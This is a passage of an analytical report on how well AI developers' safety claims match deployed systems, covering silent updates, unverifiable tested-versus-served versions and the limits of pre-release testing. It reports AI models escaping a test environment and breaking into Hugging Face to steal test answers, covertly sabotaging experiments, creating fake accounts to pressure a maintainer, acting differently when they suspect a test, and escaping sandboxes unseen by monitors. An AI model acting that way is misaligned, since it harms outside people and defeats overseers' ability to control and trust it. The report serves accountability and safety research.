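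Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its position has a second problem. The company told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. Yet it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for it. It also reported that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers had seen the model keep making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.

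OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the model was capable enough. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards under its own reading of the rule.

OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but it reviewed the activity only afterwards. It said in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The dispute is therefore about whether the framework required more than this monitoring. OpenAI's claim that it did not is poorly supported, but the framework's wording is not clear enough to prove the claim false.

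OpenAI declared its interpretation, which is better than leaving critics to discover it, but it did so in the system card for the model that benefited. A trial team would be in a similar position if it waited until its final paper to explain which outcome it had meant by an unclear registry entry. Zhu's method would miss a change like this because the framework's text stayed the same. OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in a future version, but the newest version in Zhu's September collection was still the one from April 2025.

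### After the Hugging Face breach

The argument reopened in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now".

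The breach makes OpenAI's narrower reading much less useful as a defence for later models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, so if that model could act alone for days, it met both conditions that OpenAI had described in February. The breach doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had the same ability.

Some experts thought the models had reached the next level, "Critical". OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, and promised to publish a technical report after its review. Johnston conceded that the definition of Critical left room for argument, partly because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels".

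In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might already be Critical. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, but anyone who relied on it would have been disappointed. According to Constantin, OpenAI had by then added monitoring that increased its computing costs by about 20%.

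When the Midas Project made its allegation in February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The attorney general announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

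California sued OpenAI in November. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) explains that the attorney general blames the breach on the lack of safeguards. The state still has to prove these allegations. Because the case centres on the breach, it may never settle what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

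## The version tested and the version served

A system card may mislead readers six months after publication even if the company reported its test results accurately and kept every promise in its safety framework. If the company changes the system after testing it but keeps the same name, the card describes a version that users can no longer reach. The new version may well be safer, but someone who knows only the name can't tell whether it is.

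### What can change behind one name

A developer may replace a model's weights without changing its name. Many product names are aliases for whichever snapshot the company currently recommends. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Any of those releases could have refused different requests from the one before. In *The Moving Target*, Fan (2026) found that trustworthiness scores drifted between successive versions of open chat models, and recommended tying each score to a dated version. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, with a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update.

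Running a model costs less if the host rounds its weights to a lower numerical precision, a process called quantisation. Rounding slightly shifts the probability of each possible next word, which could turn a borderline refusal into an answer. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that quantised or retrained variants can compromise safety. Of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs each model.

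System instructions are even easier to change, because an edit needs no training and takes effect immediately. Anthropic's instructions for claude.ai prevented most of the failures seen on its API, so a careless edit could presumably bring many of them back.

Filters sit outside the model, so a company can loosen one to reduce false alarms without changing any version number. Filters also differ between services. Microsoft's Azure adds default content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks, so Azure might block a prompt that the same GPT-5 model would answer through OpenAI's API.

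Companies often try a new version of a model on a small share of users or in one region, so two people who select the same model name at the same time may be using different systems.

Which models customers can use also depends on the hosting company. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, so customers there could keep using it.

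A developer's app and API can differ in any of these respects. Abraham and Bucknall found seven developers that offer both, and none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is running. A regulator who sees the chatbot misbehave therefore can't infer that products built on the API will do the same.

### One name, two refusal rates

A model's behavior under the same name can differ greatly depending on the service used to reach it. *The name is not the model* describes a June 2026 test in which 100 harmful requests were sent to "gemini-3.1-pro-preview" through Google's own API and, at the same time, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The prompts and visible settings were identical. Eleven AI graders judged that the model had complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

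Both figures are higher than an ordinary user would see, because the model was instructed to be as helpful as possible. Nearly all of the gap came from requests about subjects such as fraud, hacking and misinformation. Of the 14 most dangerous requests, on subjects such as explosives and poisoning, the model complied with two by one route and one by the other.

A dated version string is supposed to identify a fixed model. In five runs through OpenRouter within twelve days, all under the same string, the compliance rate on a cruder measure was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. Individual answers varied a lot between runs, with 36 of 100 decisions flipping between the first two, but those flips cancelled out and left the overall rate the same. Chance alone would almost never produce a fall from 57% to 19%.

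The test can't show what caused either difference. Switching off Google's adjustable safety filters barely changed its rate, which leaves the weights, hidden instructions and other parts of the system as possible causes. The test also covers only one model and one reseller, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

### Nine developers and no chain of custody

A chain of custody is a checkable link from a published test result to the exact system now being served. Abraham and Bucknall looked for one at nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and also assessed how openly seven hosting companies describe what they run.

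Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and released versions. The maximum score is 37 points. Four more questions apply only to hosts. One researcher scored every company from public documents and ordinary API access, recording the passage behind each score. The other then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not score the companies independently. If no company earned a point on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the zero.

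Developers averaged 44% of the available points, from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The totals mix important matters with minor ones, such as whether a changelog is machine-readable. Four of the individual results say more:

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| The exact snapshot tested, under a name that customers can call | 1 |
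| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

Most of these developers therefore test their models and publish the results, but they do not say how those results relate to the product.

Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it tested. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score sensibly avoids underestimating a model, but the figure may not come from the released version.

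The zero in the last row depends on a strict standard. Under the scoring guide, the test is whether an outsider can match the served model to a published evaluation, and Anthropic's fixed model names arguably allow that. But in their main analysis, Abraham and Bucknall require proof that the weights, instructions and filters are the same as in the evaluation, which no developer offers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the tested and served systems match, but this isn't evidence that any developer served something different.

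### Following GPT-5 from the system card to the API

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to show where it becomes difficult to match the version tested to the version served. An auditor checking a safety score in its system card would find scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines whose underlying versions change.

The auditor then turns to the API, which offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't list which snapshot produced the scores, so the auditor has to guess. Even if the guess is correct, the API's response doesn't prove that the instructions and filters match those in the test. The response includes a model name, but that name is OpenAI's own label.

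The auditor also can't tell which rules applied during the test, because OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service and aren't tied to particular snapshots. OpenAI's terms restrict some kinds of outside testing. If the auditor tests anyway and gets a worse score, they can't know whether the published figure was wrong or the system had changed.

OpenAI has included a "system fingerprint" in some API responses to identify the configuration behind them more precisely than the model name does. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether auditors could rely on it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. Four of the names were dated snapshots, and each of these returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. No single fingerprint accounted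 for more than 19% of a snapshot's responses.

That means the fingerprint can't serve as a stable reference, but it doesn't show that the models' behaviour changed. A fingerprint might change just because a request went to different hardware, and Ristea and Mavroudis didn't compare the answers. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers. It now lists the feature as deprecated, and its newer API doesn't include it.

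*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reached the same conclusion about documentation. It reviewed seven developers and six hosts and found that none of the 13 met its full test for a chain of custody. The two studies use the same central terms, draw on the same kind of public documents, and may share authors or data, so it is best not to count them as independent confirmation of each other.

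The ICML study also ran four small tests of live systems. They looked at:

- answers that steer a user towards safety without refusing, which a simple count of refusals could misclassify
- differences between services that offer the same model, DeepSeek V3
- differences between languages within a single service
- changes over 30 days under settings meant to make answers repeatable

Behaviour varied in all four respects. Only the tests across services and over time bear directly on substitution and updates, because behaviour can differ between languages in a system that nobody has altered. Even in those tests, the study could not identify what caused the variation, because no public record linked the systems to the versions their developers had tested.

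### The Llama 4 that ranked second

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, included a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena. LMArena is a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. The score put Maverick in second place.

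The version of Maverick that Meta entered in LMArena's ranking differed from the one it released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, which showed that the entered version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the released version to the ranking. It came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

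Meta explained that its LMArena entry was a chat-optimised version of Llama 4, one of many variants it was experimenting with. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta did not point out that the score was for a different model from the one people could download. LMArena changed its own policies and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

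Meta's claim was therefore accurate as worded but easy to misread. Meta explained why the variant existed, but not why it advertised the variant's score when launching a different model. The claim was about quality, not safety, but a developer could produce a misleading refusal rate in the same way, by testing a more cautious variant than the one it sells. LMArena could settle the matter within days because the released weights were public. If the model had been closed, outsiders would have had nothing to compare with the experimental version in the ranking.

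### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

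This went against OpenAI's published rule that models should not be sycophantic. The rule, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, was in the *Model Spec* (2025), which OpenAI had revised only two weeks earlier, on 11 April.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, OpenAI had served users at least three different systems under the name GPT-4o: the updated model, the updated model with new instructions, and the older model.

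OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

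OpenAI tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. Unlike in Meta's case, OpenAI had tested the version it served, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, the behaviour that went wrong.

The public had much less information. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later conceded that it had included too little in the release notes. It publishes system cards for "big new launches", whereas this was one of a series of updates to a model released a year earlier. Anyone who looked up GPT-4o's safety results that weekend would have found figures for an older version.

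OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release. Abraham and Bucknall would go further and set rules for responding to changes. A new dangerous capability or a large shift in refusals would require new safety tests. A measurable drift in behaviour across a large set of prompts would require new documentation, and a change to instructions, filters or routing would require a public log entry. The rule on drift might have caught the GPT-4o update, but only if some of the prompts invited flattery.

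### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Outsiders can check for model changes themselves, because a changed model's outputs usually differ slightly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses these differences in a statistical test of whether an API is serving the advertised model.

The tester first chooses some prompts. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue each one. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the API and another ten from a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). It does this for pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the API, and mixed pairs with one answer from each:

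Distance = (average matches within the trusted copy) + (average matches within the API) − 2 × (average matches in mixed pairs)

If the API is serving the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. In an invented example, two answers from the trusted copy match at 6 positions on average, two from the API match at 8, and mixed pairs match at 5, so the distance is 6 + 8 − (2 × 5) = 4. To see whether luck could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance that large, the models probably differ.

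In simulations, the test detected quantised and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) It detected a completely different model every time, except when both models belonged to the Llama family. It also usually detected when a model had received a little extra training. Training on computer code changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles, which suggests developers will struggle to confine an update's effects to one subject.

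Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They used a stricter 1% threshold and accepted two common levels of precision as faithful to the original. The test flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity failed every test, and in one of them its version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine hosting companies had disclosed any change that would affect outputs. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, was one of the companies that passed every test. Liang declared the interest, and the team published its code and a large set of model answers.

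The test has several weaknesses:

- It needs a trusted copy. Anyone can download Llama, but outsiders don't have the weights of GPT or Claude models. For those, they can only compare today's answers with ones they saved earlier, which reveals a change but not whether the earlier version was the one in the system card.
- It misses small changes. At ten answers per prompt, it was much worse at detecting a switch from full precision to the next level down (from 32 bits per number to 16).
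- It doesn't identify the cause. Quantisation, new instructions and a faulty setting can all produce a difference.
- It doesn't measure safety. A model could write different Wikipedia continuations and refuse exactly the same harmful requests, or the reverse.

The 11 flagged services therefore gave customers something other than what they would expect, but the audit doesn't show that any of them was more dangerous.

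### Newer tests and how a provider could beat them

A dishonest provider could recognise a test and send those requests to the genuine model, so Zhu and colleagues designed their method to be harder to spot. According to *DiFR* (2025), it takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a trusted local copy. It then checks how highly the local copy would have ranked the API's choice of words. If the models match, those ranks should be spread evenly. Zhu and colleagues report that the method detected quantisation, harmful retraining and hidden jailbreak instructions better than earlier tests did with the same number of queries.

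Resellers can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) detects such substitutions by comparing a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API, so it also works for closed models. It uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. In tests, it caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons, though with so few comparisons the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 17%.

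Honest companies run the same model on different hardware and software, which can look like substitution. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) adjusts for these ordinary differences, then looks for answers that remain unusual. It kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services it tested and needed only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that swapped in another model 10% of the time. Other researchers are trying to monitor a service continuously, as in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026).

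None of these methods can prove that a system is unchanged. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who knows a tester's questions could train a new version to answer them exactly as the old one did. The methods are better suited to catching routine updates and careless resellers than to catching a company determined to hide a change.

### What a content hash can and cannot cover

A content hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different code, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Programmers have long used hashes to check that they have the right version of software.

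Replicate, a hosting company, already identifies each version of a model it serves by a content hash and keeps older versions available. A researcher can record the hash beside a test result, and someone else can request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that developers could link the version tested to the version served if they wanted to. Their claim that the researcher can verify that the two versions are identical is slightly too strong, because outsiders who can't obtain the files and calculate the hash themselves have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

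A hash also covers only the data used to compute it. If OpenAI published a hash of GPT-5's weights, the hash would stay the same after the company rewrote the system prompt, loosened a filter or sent some requests to another model. In the Gemini test, both routes might have passed a check on the weights, even though one complied with far more harmful requests. A developer could also hash the system prompt and filter settings, but it may change them often, and the hashes would be of little use to an auditor unless the developer kept the old versions.

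Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* suggests that companies replace model specs with "system specs", which would describe how the whole deployed system should behave. Safety claims would also need to cover the whole system.

Hardware attestation, which uses a record signed inside protected hardware, can provide stronger evidence than a hash alone. Jin and colleagues used it to check that a safety filter had run. If the record also covers the weights and settings, any change to them changes the record, and outsiders can check it without seeing the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis note that this needs the developer's cooperation and would be expensive for a large commercial service. Attestation also fails if the developer controls the whole process that produces the signatures.

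Google and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tried hardware attestation in a pilot reported in August 2026. AVERI tested a Gemini model on prompts Google couldn't see, without seeing the model's weights, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot still required some trust in Google. AVERI gave Google its results in confidence, and neither published a safety score.

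## Why good test results can fail to predict use

Even if a developer reports its results honestly and serves exactly the version it tested, users can see worse behaviour than the system card would lead them to expect. The test may have been too small to reveal rare failures, or the model may have behaved better because the prompts looked like a test. The test may also have differed from real use, in which people reach the model through a product with its own safeguards and sometimes talk to it for hours.

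### What zero failures can show

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result. The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time. To claim less than one failure in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 clean trials.

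The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a developer writes 72 scenarios, runs each one ten times and sees no failures. If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. If it always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the nine repeats add no information, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

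Most cases fall in between. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials the runs are equivalent to with the formula 720 ÷ (1 + 9r), where r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

| Correlation between runs (r) | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

The developer can't tell from these results which row applies, because it can't measure how failures cluster without observing some. The cautious choice is to report 4%. Even that figure assumes the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the situations the model will meet in use, when in practice someone wrote them.

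*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated AI company in which a model had to run an experiment that it might object to. Twelve models each went through the simulation 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, and Kimi K2.6 made a covert change in one. The other ten models did nothing covert in their 200 runs.

The 1.5% bound, which is 3 divided by 200, applies to the average rate across ten different models. Each model had only 20 runs, so the bound for any one of them is 15%. All 200 runs also used the same scenario, which the researchers had refined mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would make it misbehave.

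### People who adapt

The 0.4% and 4% figures both describe a fixed mix of situations, so they don't cover people who adapt to a safeguard. An attacker keeps changing the prompt until something works, then reuses it and perhaps shares it. A safeguard that fails on one prompt in 100,000 would almost certainly pass a test of 720 prompts, but it could still fail nearly every time for someone who has found a prompt that defeats it.

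A model may do well against replayed attacks because they were designed for other models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which human testers had coaxed particular models into breaking their instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI (2025) noted that this was to be expected because the testers had aimed the attacks at OpenAI's own models. The Claude models could have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

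Measuring how long skilled attackers need is more informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed its testers as they searched for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

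### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. It weakens a safety claim because a test is a good guide to use only if the model behaves the same way in both. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will be too good. Running more trials that the model recognises as tests won't help, because they only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely.

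Suspicion of being tested is now very common among models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as intended) in 96% of cases. Anthropic found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than its other recent models did. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

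The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, not how often this changed its behaviour. It is also hard to interpret without a figure for real use. If the model also suspects a test in 96% of ordinary tasks, its behaviour in tests could be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. If it does so in only 5%, the tests mostly show how it behaves when it suspects a test, which users will rarely see.

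Anthropic checks whether treating a situation as a test affects what a model does. An investigator reviews each test transcript with interpretability tools, which read the model's internal states, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But as the blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers can't tell whether to discount Anthropic's other results, or by how much.

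A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, UK AISI set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

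*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that nothing was real therefore can't explain all of its behaviour. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly decides people are simulated during a test could make the same mistake in real use.

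According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one from test awareness might not.

Comparing runs with and without suspicion rarely shows whether suspicion changed a model's behavior. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, but 20 runs are far too few to show an effect. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had privately considered that it might be in a test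 in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A stronger experiment would suppress the model's internal signs of suspicion, rerun the same scenarios and compare the results.

### Testing the model without the product

Testers often switch off a product's outer safeguards, such as its filters, because a filter that blocks a harmful answer also hides how the model would have responded. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some of these safeguards for their joint safety tests in 2025. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, Anthropic wanted to see the most concerning actions the models might attempt if given the chance. OpenAI cautioned that its results were not "directly representative of real-world misbehavior".

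Such tests measure the model rather than the product people use, which may include extra tools. For example, one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy restricted tools such as web browsing. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. A user whose chatbot can look things up might see fewer refusals from Claude and fewer mistakes from o3.

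For some requests, the product doesn't use the tested model. When Claude Fable 5.2's filters block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A test of Fable's underlying model on hacking requests can therefore be a poor guide to the answers Fable users get. The nine bad runs out of 43 aren't an estimate for Fable 5 either, because AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

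A developer that dismisses a bad test result because the product has filters needs separate evidence that those filters would have caught the failures. A product may also give the model things the test left out, such as access to a user's files and email, which make a mistake more harmful.

### Long conversations

Many safety tests grade only one reply or a few. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. It said ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI promised to strengthen its protections for long conversations. The next month, it announced that it would start routing some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model.

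Longer conversations carry more risk even if the safeguards never weaken, because each reply is another chance to fail, just as each attempt is in a repeated attack. If a model fails on 0.1% of replies, independently, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of at least one failure. If the safeguards do weaken, the chance is higher, since the failure rate by the two-hundredth reply might be well above 0.1%. Developers can separate the two effects by reporting the failure rate per reply at several points in a conversation.

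In the 2025 exchange, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 generally followed their instructions well, but a user could still get them to break the rules by nudging them repeatedly. Someone in distress who returns to the same subject for hours may unintentionally have much the same effect.

### Making tests more like real use

Developers can make a test harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated a research assistant at an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. When asked to tell transcripts of these tests from transcripts of real coding work, the models did little better than chance. But the models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are much older than Mythos 5.2, so the same simulation might not fool a current model. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt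 their answers* (2026) points out that small details can give a test away, such as a simulated tool that returns inconsistent data.

Developers can also build test cases from real use. They take conversations that users had with an older model, remove personal details, have the new model write the next reply, and grade that reply. These conversations have a more natural mix of requests than invented scenarios and fewer signs of being a test. The method works less well for agents, because the tester has to simulate the websites and files that the agent would have used. It also can't cover uses that begin only after the new model is released.

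A developer using this method could predict a failure rate before release and compare it with the rate it observed afterwards. If it predicted two failures in 10,000 conversations and found six, readers would know to treat its next prediction with caution. The comparison would be fair only if the same grader scored both sets of conversations.

In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low" in its earlier published assessment. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In four of these incidents, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The incidents happened during testing, so they don't show how well Anthropic's tests predict ordinary use.

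### Monitoring after release

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and handling incidents. OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

Monitoring can cover far more behaviour than a test can. When Anthropic searched its old test transcripts for signs of internet access, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found four incidents, and Anthropic reported no others of similar severity. This is some evidence that the method works, though Anthropic already knew about all four.

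A monitor is often an AI model that reviews another model's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of these techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

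One of AISI's experiments tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox without triggering a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so even the 16% is a poor estimate for the released product.

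Models now need to write down less of their reasoning, which can leave less for monitors to read. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know a monitor is watching.

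AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. In the sandbox experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. But a monitor that misses some failures makes the observed failure rate too low, so a developer that predicts two failures in 10,000 conversations and then observes two may still have underestimated the true rate.

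## What outside testers found in released systems

Outsiders can't monitor a developer's traffic, but they can test the released product and compare its behaviour with what the developer has published. Since 2025, academics, journalists, a child-safety group and a US government watchdog have done this. Some tested standing rules for how models should behave, and others tested safeguards companies had announced for particular products.

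### Testing models against their developers' rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, using each developer's own model as the judge. This is a deliberately low standard, and a developer whose model fails it can't attribute the result to a judge biased against the company.

The team split OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 rules, Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into 49, and a Google document into 23. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then invented situations to test each rule. For the rule that a model should be "rationally optimistic", one situation involved a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts for each situation, answered them, graded its own answers from 1 to 5, and used the grades to pick situations for the next round. After three rounds, the team kept 20 prompts per rule, including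 some that GPT-4.1 had answered well and some it had answered badly.

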